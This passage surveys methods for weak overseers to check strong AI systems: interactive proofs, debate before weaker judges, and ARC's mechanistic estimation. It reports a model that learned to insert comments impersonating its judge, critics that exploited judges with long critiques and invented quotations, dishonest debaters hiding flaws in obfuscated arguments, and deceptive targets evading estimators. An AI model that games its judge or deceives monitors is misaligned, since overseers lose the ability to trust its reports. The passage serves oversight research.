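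A verifier can estimate a model's error rate by testing it on a random sample. But if the model gets 20% of cases wrong, the verifier can't tell from that sample whether another model in the class would get only 5% wrong. The 2021 paper found a class for which a verifier with a prover's help can check this using far fewer labelled examples than learning takes. For another class, the prover has to choose inputs and ask for their labels, while the verifier needs only random examples. There is also a class for which verification needs almost as many examples as learning. According to *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), Mutreja and Shafer extended the approach to more general statistical algorithms in 2022.

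All of this assumes the verifier has correctly labelled examples. It can get them for spam or tumours, but nobody has a trusted set of computations labelled "person" and "not a person". The guarantee is also about average error, so a user can't use it to determine whether the model is right about a particular case.

### Models trained to prove their answers

Amit and colleagues make individual answers checkable by training a model to output a proof with each one. A person writes the verifier and proves that it is sound for every input and every prover. The model has no such guarantee and is judged by how often it convinces the verifier on typical inputs.

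The experiment used a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters, which had to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. The proof consists of two more integers. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6 and the proof could be −1 and 3, because −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The verifier checks this equation and checks that 6 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must also divide −1 × 84 + 3 × 30, which is 6, so none can be larger than 6. An answer of 12 would fail because 12 does not divide 30, and an answer of 3 would fail because no multiples of 84 and 30 add up to 3. The verifier never accepts a false answer, so the soundness error is zero.

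Without proofs, the model answered 99.8% of questions correctly. After training on examples that included correct proofs, it was right 98.8% of the time but proved only 60.3% of its answers. The researchers then let it attempt proofs and reinforced the attempts that the verifier accepted, which raised the share of answers it proved to 78.3%. The model learns only from successful attempts in this method, so it must already be able to prove some answers. It proved the most answers, 96%, after training on examples that included both correct proofs and intermediate steps of the calculation.

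The model and verifier together act as a test that may return "don't know". It never accepts a wrong answer, but with the simplest training it failed to confirm nearly two in five correct answers. A target may likewise be able to do something well without being able to prove that it has.

Each task needs its own verifier and, so far, its own trained model. The second training method is used much more widely than the proofs. Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of this method. But when the reward only compares the final answer with a stored answer, the user still gets no proof that the model's answer to a new question is correct.

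Other researchers train the verifier as well. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) calls a prover checkable if some verifier accepts all of its correct solutions and no incorrect solution from anyone. A learned verifier may not meet this standard on unfamiliar inputs, so *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies verifiers that must reject every false line of reasoning on most problems from some distribution, even if they also reject some correct reasoning. It assumes that correct reasoning from a "gold standard" source is available for training, so someone must still be able to recognize a correct answer.

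### From a certified computation to its meaning

A proof of inference can show whether the table of Alice's answers or the simulation of Alice produced a response, because the two programs have different fingerprints even though their outputs are identical. If the table has been obfuscated, whoever obfuscated it can cooperate by revealing the original table and the obfuscator's random choices. The monitor can then repeat the obfuscation and check that the result matches the obfuscated program.

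Even so, the proof doesn't account for everything the machine did. It shows that the stated network gives this output for this prompt, but the same hardware could have simulated Alice as well. The proof also comes after the run, which is too late for a nonperson predicate.

A prover could instead prove in advance that a property holds for all possible runs, if someone has defined the property. *iSMC* (2026) adds interactive proofs to a model checker, a program that determines whether a system satisfies a formally stated property, such as never reaching a forbidden state. For a neural network, such a property could be that unit 4,512 never exceeds 0.8. Proving that the network never models Alice would first require someone to define what modelling Alice means in terms of the network's states.

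The definition could be quite complicated without being beyond a weak verifier. For example, a network might count as modeling Alice if some short rule translates its states into her mental states so that every step of the network matches a step in her thinking. If a computer could check each match using polynomial memory, the claim that no such rule exists would be in PSPACE and would therefore have an interactive proof, though the prover might take impossibly long to produce it.

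It is hard to know whether a definition is right. If it leaves out some of the ways a network could model Alice, the protocol will certify the wrong thing, even with a soundness error of 10⁻³¹. Similarly, the game proves to the colour-blind man that the pens differ, but the difference could be a scratch rather than their colour. Interactive proofs make up for a monitor's lack of time or skill, but the monitor still needs to know what makes a computation a person.

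### When the verifier has to ask a person

People can sometimes judge whether a case is acceptable without being able to define the standard they use, so a protocol might consult them. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) treats human judgment as an *oracle*, a function that the prover and verifier can query but not inspect. The usual proof that IP = PSPACE doesn't work with such an oracle. In the sumcheck example, the verifier had to calculate *g*(5, 7), even though *x* and *y* stood for truth values. A person who can judge real cases can't judge one in which "true" has been replaced by 5.

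More sophisticated protocols don't work in general either. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that some computations with an oracle have no efficient interactive proof. For example, if the result depends on each of a million oracle answers, the verifier has to check them all.

Chen and colleagues find two exceptions. One is a *robust* computation, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. If that fraction is 1%, their most query-efficient protocol needs on the order of a hundred queries, however many the full computation makes. The other is an oracle that is itself a low-degree polynomial, for which one query is enough. They argue that robustness is a natural requirement when human judgment is involved, because people make mistakes, and that designers can add it by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

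That is reasonable for judging whether a long contract is broadly sound, but not for finding a person inside a computation. Suppose people could judge each of a million parts of a computation, and exactly one part is a person. The overall verdict depends on that one part, so the computation is not robust, and a verifier that checks 1,000 parts at random will miss the person 99.9% of the time. Asking ten people about every part doesn't help, because the ten answers that matter are still only a millionth of the total. Nobody has shown that human judgments about persons behave like a low-degree polynomial, either. In theory, a second prover that argues the opposite side can solve the problem by pointing the verifier to the part that matters, which is the idea behind AI safety debate.

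## Debate before a weaker judge

Supporters of debate hope that two strong systems arguing opposite sides can lead a weak judge to the right answer, because each can point out the other's mistakes. They hope this works even when the answer depends on human judgment and nobody can state the question formally.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Debate works best when two parties disagree about the result of a long deterministic computation. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) shows how a weak client can get the right answer from several servers if at least one is honest, without knowing which one.

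Suppose two servers add up the numbers from 1 to 8, and one reports 36 while the other reports 37. The judge asks both for their running total after four numbers. Both report 10, so the disagreement must start later. After six numbers they report 21 and 22, so it starts at the fifth or sixth. After five they both report 15, so the only step left in dispute is adding 6 to 15, which the judge can do without help.

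That took three questions for eight steps, and each extra question doubles the number of steps the judge can handle. Forty questions are enough for 2⁴⁰ steps, about 1.1 trillion.

A real program's memory may be too large to send back and forth, so the servers send short fingerprints of it, computed with a hash function. The method is then secure only if nobody can find two different memory states with the same fingerprint. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype for Windows programs and ran it on commercial cloud servers.

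The method doesn't need an elaborate proof like Solberg's, but a second server has to repeat the computation. If both servers make the same mistake, which could easily happen if they are copies of one AI, the judge has no dispute to examine. *Refereed Learning* (2025) extends the idea from computations to trained models. Two competing provers help a weak learner assess models it can only query.

### Debate as a game

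Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a similar contest for questions that people have to judge. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a human then decides which gave the most true and useful information. One wins exactly when the other loses, and developers train them by playing them against each other.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program and another that reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI defends the function by tracing through it, and the reviewer objects to a step that calls a library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use. The judge can look up the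 version without understanding the rest of the program.

If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who runs in polynomial time can decide every problem in PSPACE. A debater can force a win if there is an opening statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement, and so on until the judge approves. The standard example of a hardest problem in PSPACE is deciding whether a statement that alternates "there is" and "for every" in this way is true.

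Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that this approach, unlike the theorem about single provers, still works when some steps are questions that only a human can answer.

The judge may also need to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater writes down the output of every gate in a logic circuit, and the other names a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, its claimed output and its two inputs. That is log₂ *s* + 3 bits for a circuit of *s* gates, or about 43 bits for a trillion gates.

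The PSPACE result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is right about the small question at the end. Either assumption could be wrong, and the first is a problem even with an ideal judge.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics questions with people as debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and they called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

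Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, and splits this claim into two parts, that no prime factor is below some number X and that none is above it. The honest debater knows that at least one part is false. But a debater who could always tell which part is false could also find the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for numbers this large. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range again. Getting down to a single number takes over a thousand rounds, and a debater who guesses every time has less than one chance in 10³⁰⁰ of ending at a factor.

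The honest server didn't have this difficulty, because it had carried out the disputed computation and knew the correct state at every midpoint. But the honest debater knows on other grounds that the conclusion is false, and those grounds don't show where the argument for it goes wrong.

The judge can't simply side with whoever says there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument. Whether or not the argument has a flaw, almost any step the judge inspects will be correct.

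Barnes and Christiano doubt that the RSA example would fool a judge in practice, because factoring is so obviously harder than following a proof that the quick test works. But they could build less obvious versions for all the physics questions they had been studying. In these, the debater picks a plausible sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. If the answer is wrong, about five of ten such sub-claims will be false, and five false assumptions make it easy to support a false conclusion. The debater doesn't need to know which five are false, so questioning the debater won't reveal them.

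They concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish only what somebody could verify with about that much computing power. An expert may be justifiably 90% confident in an answer because of long experience, yet be unable to give an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Many of a strong model's answers may likewise be well founded without the model being able to give an argument that a weaker judge could check.

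### Writing the argument out, or estimating where it fails

One way to avoid obfuscation is to make the debaters write out the whole argument. In *doubly-efficient debate*, introduced in 2023, an AI that has drafted a long contract, for example, also writes down its reasoning. Its opponent points to a faulty step, and a human judges that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win in polynomial time against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and that the number of human judgments stays the same however long the computation is. The result also holds, under further conditions, when human answers vary at random.

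Debate assumes that the debaters can produce reasoning that careful people could check from beginning to end. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why they may not be able to. A computation can be short in a form that an AI can judge but far too long to write down in a form that a human can judge.

*Prover-estimator debate*, from 2025, returns to splitting claims but doesn't require the honest side to find the flaw. The prover splits a claim into sub-claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then must pick a sub-claim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

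Suppose a false claim rests on four sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 25% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is off by only 25 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way again, the error falls to about 6 points. Since the reward depends on the error, the prover gets very little reward for an obfuscated argument.

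Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every dishonest prover there is an estimator that wins on average without vastly more computing power. The number of sub-claims at each level has to stay small, because the computation needed for estimating grows exponentially with that number. The proof doesn't show developers how to build the estimator, because its construction uses the correct answers at every stage. In practice, developers would have to find a good estimator some other way during training.

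An honest prover can win against any estimator, but only with a *stable* argument, meaning one where small errors in the sub-claims make little difference to the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to change the majority. If only 50 of 99 studies find that it works, one mistake is enough. A prover who has only fragile arguments like the second loses even when the claim is true. An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect, but a revision of July 2026 fixes this.

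*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimator with a challenger, who can win immediately by showing that an argument is too fragile. Otherwise, the challenger picks a sub-claim at random and disputes it. If the prover says that two thirds of the studies are favourable when at most half are, at least a quarter of the studies cited as favourable are not, so the challenger has at least a one in four chance of picking a false sub-claim.

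If the debate has three such levels, the chance of ending at a false statement is at least 1 in 64, so 300 debates would have about a 99% chance of reaching one. With 99 sub-claims at each level, checking everything would take about 970,000 judgments. This guarantee holds for each question, whereas the 2025 guarantee holds only on average. Honesty is the best strategy for each side, whatever the other does.

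Li and colleagues measure fragility by a number ρ, which is 4 in this example. They prove that if the debaters can only query human judgment as a black box, no protocol can find a flaw *d* levels down with many fewer than ρᵈ queries. Better protocols would have to exploit some structure in how people judge.

This is a serious obstacle to using debate to show that a computation contains no person. The claim that none of a million parts is a person fails if a single part is one, so ρ is a million. This fragility doesn't matter if the challenger can see where the person is. Otherwise, the challenger can only search at random or object that the argument is fragile, and that objection defeats the claim even when the claim is true. A nonperson predicate can tolerate this error, but it would clear very few computations without a less fragile argument, such as one based on a limit on memory. The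 opposite claim, that one particular part is a person, is stable because it depends only on that part.

### Experiments with weaker judges

None of these theorems shows that real debaters and judges behave as the proofs require. In most experiments, researchers compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, or with a judge deciding without help.

In early experiments, the results depended on whether the judge could see the evidence. Khan and co-authors found in 2024 that debate between stronger models helped weaker judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. In the same year, Kenton and co-authors let judges see everything the debaters saw, and the judges did not consistently do better with debate than by answering directly. Some of the benefit in the first study may therefore have come from debaters quoting the hidden text.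 Both experiments are relevant to a monitor with a record of every activation, because it has access to all the evidence but no time to read most of it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested judges that could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic (the same model in another role) agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

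| Debater | Judge | Task | Change from consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7.3 to +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the last two pairs the critic was no better at this, even though the debater was better at solving the problems. Those judges also did less checking when there was a critic. For example, gpt-oss-20B checked the solution itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16–31% with a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could measure both things before relying on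 debate. Further rounds of argument after the critic's opening statement made no measurable difference.

Debate can also help human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half started with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. When the researchers combined several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

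The judge did improve, but was still wrong 42% of the time, which is too often for a reliable monitor. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to about 79% (not a statistically significant drop), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

These experiments used models that nobody had trained to win debates. A model rewarded for convincing a judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and it did so in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

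Adding a jointly trained critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy stayed near that peak. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because in a real application nobody would have the correct answers needed to judge when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was wrong. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but leave less room to explain a subtle error. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

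In another test, the critic earned rewards for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that was. The critic could classify solutions accurately but was slow to learn to persuade the judge. So a strong system may be able to identify the right answer and still fail to convince a weaker judge of it.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) measured how oversight changes as the overseen system gets stronger. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, it compared four games: debate, the hidden-role game Mafia, a game about backdoors in code, and wargames. It measured gaps in ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means the stronger player can expect to score about ten points for every one the weaker player scores. At a given gap, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but in all four games it succeeded less often as the overseen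 system grew stronger.

In theory, the gap between the judge and the debaters shouldn't matter, because the two debaters are equally strong and the judge only has to settle one small question. The decline suggests that real debates often end before they reach a question small enough for the judge to settle. A good result with today's models is therefore weak evidence that debate will work when the gap is much larger.

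### Debating what activations mean

The judges in these experiments ruled on texts, programs and answers. Monitoring would require rulings on claims about a network's internals, such as the claim that certain activations encode the user's age. Two AI systems with full access to the network could debate such a claim.

If they disagree about what the activations were, the judge can halve the computation until a single multiplication remains, provided that the arithmetic is exactly repeatable. If they agree on the numbers, the side making the claim can break it into predictions that the judge can test:

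- A fixed formula applied to these activations estimates age to within five years for most of 1,000 new users whose ages are known.
- Replacing the activations with those recorded for a much older user changes the network's advice about pensions.
- The same replacement leaves its answers to arithmetic questions unchanged.

The judge doesn't have to understand the network to run these tests and compare the results with the predictions. The opponent looks for the test that the formula is most likely to fail. It might argue that the activations track the topic of conversation rather than the user's age, since older users ask about pensions more often, and propose testing the formula on retired people who ask about school homework and teenagers who ask about pensions. A weak judge might never have thought of this test, but can easily see whether the formula passes it.

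Claims like these also suit the protocols that require stability, because a few wrong ages among 1,000 users won't change the overall result. The claim that nothing in the network encodes age is much harder to defend, because one overlooked set of activations would make it false.

The debaters may still disagree about what "encode" means. One may think it is enough that the formula works, while the other insists that the network must use the information. But once they agree on a meaning, the judge can test the claim.

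A debate over whether a computation is a person begins in the same way. The debaters can argue about whether it stores facts about Alice, whether it steps through states that correspond to her perceiving and deciding, and whether those states produce its answers. With agreed definitions, the judge could test each of these points by experiment. However, an experiment that runs the computation may create a person, and so may a debater that simulates Alice to work out its next argument.

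Suppose the debaters agree on every fact about how the computation works, but one still says that a process of this kind is a person and the other, perhaps following Searle, says that no program is. Splitting the dispute further doesn't help, because no experiment the judge could run would favour either side. Unlike in the dispute between the servers, the judge doesn't know how to carry out the last step.

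The theorems about debate all assume that the human answers the final question correctly. If the judge cannot tell which answer is correct, the more persuasive debater may win, and stronger debaters make this worse. Kenton and colleagues raise a similar concern about subjective questions, where a judge may find it much harder than in mathematics to tell sound reasoning from plausible talk.

In some cases, the debaters could avoid the question by arguing about whether the computation stays within an agreed limit, such as the memory limit. The judge could then settle the dispute by measurement.

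## Explanations that a simple algorithm can check

Debate needs a judge who can settle the small question left at the end. Researchers at ARC want to replace that judge with an algorithm. They believe that a network's structure explains any surprising property the network has, and that someone could write the explanation in a form a simple algorithm can use, even if no human could follow it.

The belief comes from mathematics. Mathematicians think, without a proof, that every digit appears equally often in the decimal expansion of π. It would be an outrageous coincidence if 3 made up 11% of the digits, and there is no sign of any reason why it would. Timothy Gowers generalised this into a *no-coincidence principle*, which holds that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. The reason doesn't have to be a proof. For example, primes that leave remainder 3 when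 divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave remainder 1. Informally, this is because the two remainders balance only in a count that also gives some weight to squares of primes. The square of an odd prime always leaves remainder 1, so the primes themselves must lean towards remainder 3.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives a small example, a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. If each output were a coin toss, the chance of this would be 1 in 2²⁵⁶. The output is always "true" because one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other half, and the last gate outputs "true" if either half does. A checker can confirm this with 23 yes-or-no observations about the gates, without trying any inputs. A circuit of the same design with 100 inputs would need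 about 300 observations, while trying every input would take about 10³⁰ runs.

ARC scores an explanation by adding the bits needed to check it and the bits of surprise that remain. The small circuit's behaviour has 256 bits of surprise without an explanation, and this explanation brings the total down to 23.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns Gowers's idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. A circuit is *reversible* if every gate turns different inputs into different outputs, so the circuit can be run backwards. A reversible circuit *C* with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits has property *P* if no input that ends in *n* zeros gives an output that also ends in *n* zeros.

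The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier *V* that receives a circuit and an *advice string*, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property *P*, some advice string of polynomial length makes *V* accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes *V* accept.

Property *P* is extremely unlikely to hold by chance. An input that ends in *n* zeros has 2*n* other bits, so there are 2²ⁿ such inputs. If the circuit acts like a random permutation, each one has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that ends in *n* zeros, and on average 2ⁿ of them will. The chance that none does is (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) raised to the power 2²ⁿ, or about e to the power −2ⁿ. When *n* is 10, about a million inputs each have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving such an output, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

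Some circuits do have the property, such as one that flips every bit and so turns final zeros into ones. But there are too few circuits for others to be likely to have it by chance. ARC suggests random circuits with *n*² layers of *n* gates each. When *n* is 30, such a circuit can be described in less than a million bits, so there are fewer than 2 to the power 1 million of them. A random permutation has property *P* with a probability of about 1 in 2 to the power 1.5 billion. So if unstructured circuits behave like random permutations, essentially every circuit with *P* must have some special structure. The conjecture is that this structure can also always be described in a short advice string.

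Simpler versions of the conjecture are uninteresting. If *P* were "outputs 1 for every input", *V* could ignore the advice and run the circuit on a few random inputs. Many random circuits also give the same output for every input, so the property would not be surprising.

The conjecture would be far stronger if *V* never accepted a circuit that lacks *P*. Every accepted advice string would then be a proof of *P*, and this would give short proofs that unsolvable logic puzzles are unsolvable. This is because any puzzle with *n* true-or-false variables can be turned into a reversible circuit whose input is three blocks of *n* bits, *x*, *y* and *z*. The circuit leaves *x* and *y* alone and flips every bit of *z* unless *x* solves the puzzle. It is reversible because running it twice restores the input. If *z* is all zeros, the output ends in *n* zeros exactly when *x* is a solution, so the circuit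 has property *P* exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A footnote in ARC's post mistakenly has "satisfiable" here instead of "unsatisfiable".

Short proofs for all unsolvable puzzles would mean that NP equals coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers a computer can check in polynomial time. Most theorists believe the two classes differ. ARC describes the stronger version as changing 99% to 100%, but a literal 100% is impossible because *V* has to accept the few random circuits that do have the property.

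As stated, the conjecture gives a monitor that is complete but may not be sound, which is the reverse of what a nonperson predicate needs. Suppose a circuit leaves its first *n* bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 2*n*. Then only 2ⁿ different cases matter, and the chance that none of them violates *P* is about 37%. *V* has to accept the circuits that have *P* by this kind of luck. The unchanged bits are the only structure its advice can use, so *V* will probably also accept many of the 63% that lack *P*. This is consistent with the 99% condition, because such circuits are a tiny fraction of random ones. But real targets are highly structured, and the conjecture doesn't limit how many of those *V* wrongly accepts.

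ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, is impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has *P* by chance. Disproving it would also be hard. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* points out that a suitable *V* exists if NP equals coNP, so a disproof would show that NP and coNP differ, and hence that P and NP differ. The same post shows that, under an extra assumption, the 99% can be brought arbitrarily close to its limit, though checking may become much slower. Its author leans towards thinking the conjecture false. An ARC researcher replied that the strengthened version seems plausible too. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose a setting closer to AI, namely wide networks whose activation functions average zero. They chose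 these networks because their outputs are nearly independent.

### Matching random sampling

A monitor often needs a number instead of a yes or no, such as how often a network will do something catastrophic. If a detector outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, its average output over random inputs is the probability of catastrophe. The usual way to estimate this average is to run the network on random inputs and average the detector's outputs. The expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by the number of runs, so with 100 runs it is 1% of the variance.

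The *matching sampling principle*, from ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), holds that reasoning from the weights can do at least as well. For every network architecture there should be an estimator that receives the weights, an explanation, a context *c* and a tolerance ε. The explanation may be at most a constant multiple of the length of the weights. The estimator has to meet three requirements:

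- It takes no longer than a constant multiple of the time for 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the output.
- It is *mechanistic*.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, explains it as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose an estimator has a rough argument that a network's average output is 0, then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the argument links those inputs to the rest. This caution is right for a network that behaves well only when somebody is testing it, though it seems perverse for an ordinary one.

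The context *c* prevents the estimator from copying the average output from the explanation. The network's output depends on *c* as well as on the random input, so the estimator has to find the average for whichever *c* it receives. A context of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values, too many for a short explanation to list the answers. The error bound applies only on average over contexts because a context could encode an arbitrary program, and no explanation written beforehand could cover every program.

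Using a network's structure, we can estimate a rare event's probability with far fewer samples. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If we can tell from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling the whole event would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three conditions separately takes only about three million. However, if a single hidden cause can trigger all three conditions at once, the true probability could be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

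An explanation is only useful if someone can find it, so ARC also has a version of the principle in which an explaining algorithm runs alongside training. It is given the same random choices as the training algorithm and takes about as much time. Training adds structure to a network gradually, and ARC hopes that the explaining algorithm can record each piece as it forms. If so, training and explaining a network would take roughly twice as much computation as training alone.

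The estimator doesn't verify the explanation. Suppose training consists of trying many random networks and keeping the one with the strangest average output. The explainer can observe this process, but it has no short proof that the chosen network is an extreme case. ARC expects that checking would take the allowed time multiplied by the size of the network's weights, which would be impractical. Unlike the verifier in an interactive proof, the estimator has to trust the explainer, so developers can't safely let the target write its own explanation.

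### Random networks and small trained ones

The best results so far are for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied layered ReLU networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their method estimates a network's average output by describing the distribution of activations in one layer and calculating how the next layer changes it, without running the network on any inputs.

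Suppose a unit has weights 3 and 4, and its two inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weighted sum then has mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so the average activation is 5/√(2π), or about 2. In later layers the activations are correlated and no longer follow an exact bell curve, so the method also tracks covariances and higher-order corrections, together called *cumulants*.

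On networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. For polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues prove that at any fixed depth their method beats sampling once the network is wide enough. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The code often takes longer to run than sampling, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges, because nobody has optimised it for the hardware.

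The results on rare events matter more for a monitor. Sampling 5,695 runs gives almost no information about an event with a probability of 1 in 570,000. Wu and colleagues estimated such probabilities with a typical error under 30%, using about the same amount of computation.

In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, ARC also matched sampling on problems without networks, including random logic puzzles. ARC launched a contest with a $100,000 prize pool to get better methods for deep networks (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the final round used random networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, and entries closed on 17 October 2026.

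Trained networks are much harder to explain because training can make particular high-order corrections important, and the method for random networks discards most of those. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks for testing explanations. Some of them take a list of numbers and are trained to output the position of the second largest.

The smallest of these has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It multiplies each number by its own coefficient and compares the results. Where errors are possible, the two coefficients are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the network fails only when the numbers are almost equal. This happens for about 1 in 13,000 random inputs, which closely matches the measured error rate. The explanation comes to about 40 bits. ARC thinks training plausibly applied that much selection to the network, and so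 regards the network as fully understood.

A network with 32 parameters reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. Researchers used its approximate symmetries to estimate its accuracy about as efficiently as sampling does. Another network, with 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers found one unit that tracks the largest number so far and others that compute the largest number with one left out, but they couldn't turn this into a good estimate of the accuracy. ARC says that doing so would be a major breakthrough. Anyone can measure this network's accuracy by running it a few thousand times, but that doesn't explain the accuracy. ARC wants to fully explain language models, which have billions of parameters.

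### Estimates instead of proofs

Understanding a network can also shorten an ordinary proof about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. They tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs.

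The most direct proof is to run the network on every input, which takes about 16.8 million runs for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. But these networks work by paying most attention to the largest number and then copying whatever they attend to. A proof can check those two steps separately, on small groups of numbers instead of whole lists. The work in one such proof grows with the cube of the number of possible values, and 64³ is about 262,000.

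The shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. ARC, which supported the work, explains that a proof has to allow for the worst interference each part of the network could cause in the others, even when the interference is incidental. These allowances add up, much as they do in interval analysis, so ARC considers proofs about large networks unworkable. It prefers to assume that parts don't interact until someone points out an interaction, and then to revise the estimate. Gabriel Wu applied this approach to the transformer from the 2024 paper, and his estimates were much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

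Using an estimate instead of a proof gives up soundness. A proved bound of 90% holds even if someone has overlooked something, but an estimate of 99% can be badly wrong if the explanation misses one important structure, and a deceptive target could have such a structure.

These estimates also depend on the undefined word "mechanistic", and in 2026 ARC tried to find a formal substitute for it. Its researchers conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling by enough to make its "cumulative squared error" finite. This is roughly the total of its squared errors as the computing budget grows. For sampling, the squared errors shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so their total is infinite. If the conjecture were true, researchers might have found mechanistic estimators by having AI systems search for any estimator with a finite total.

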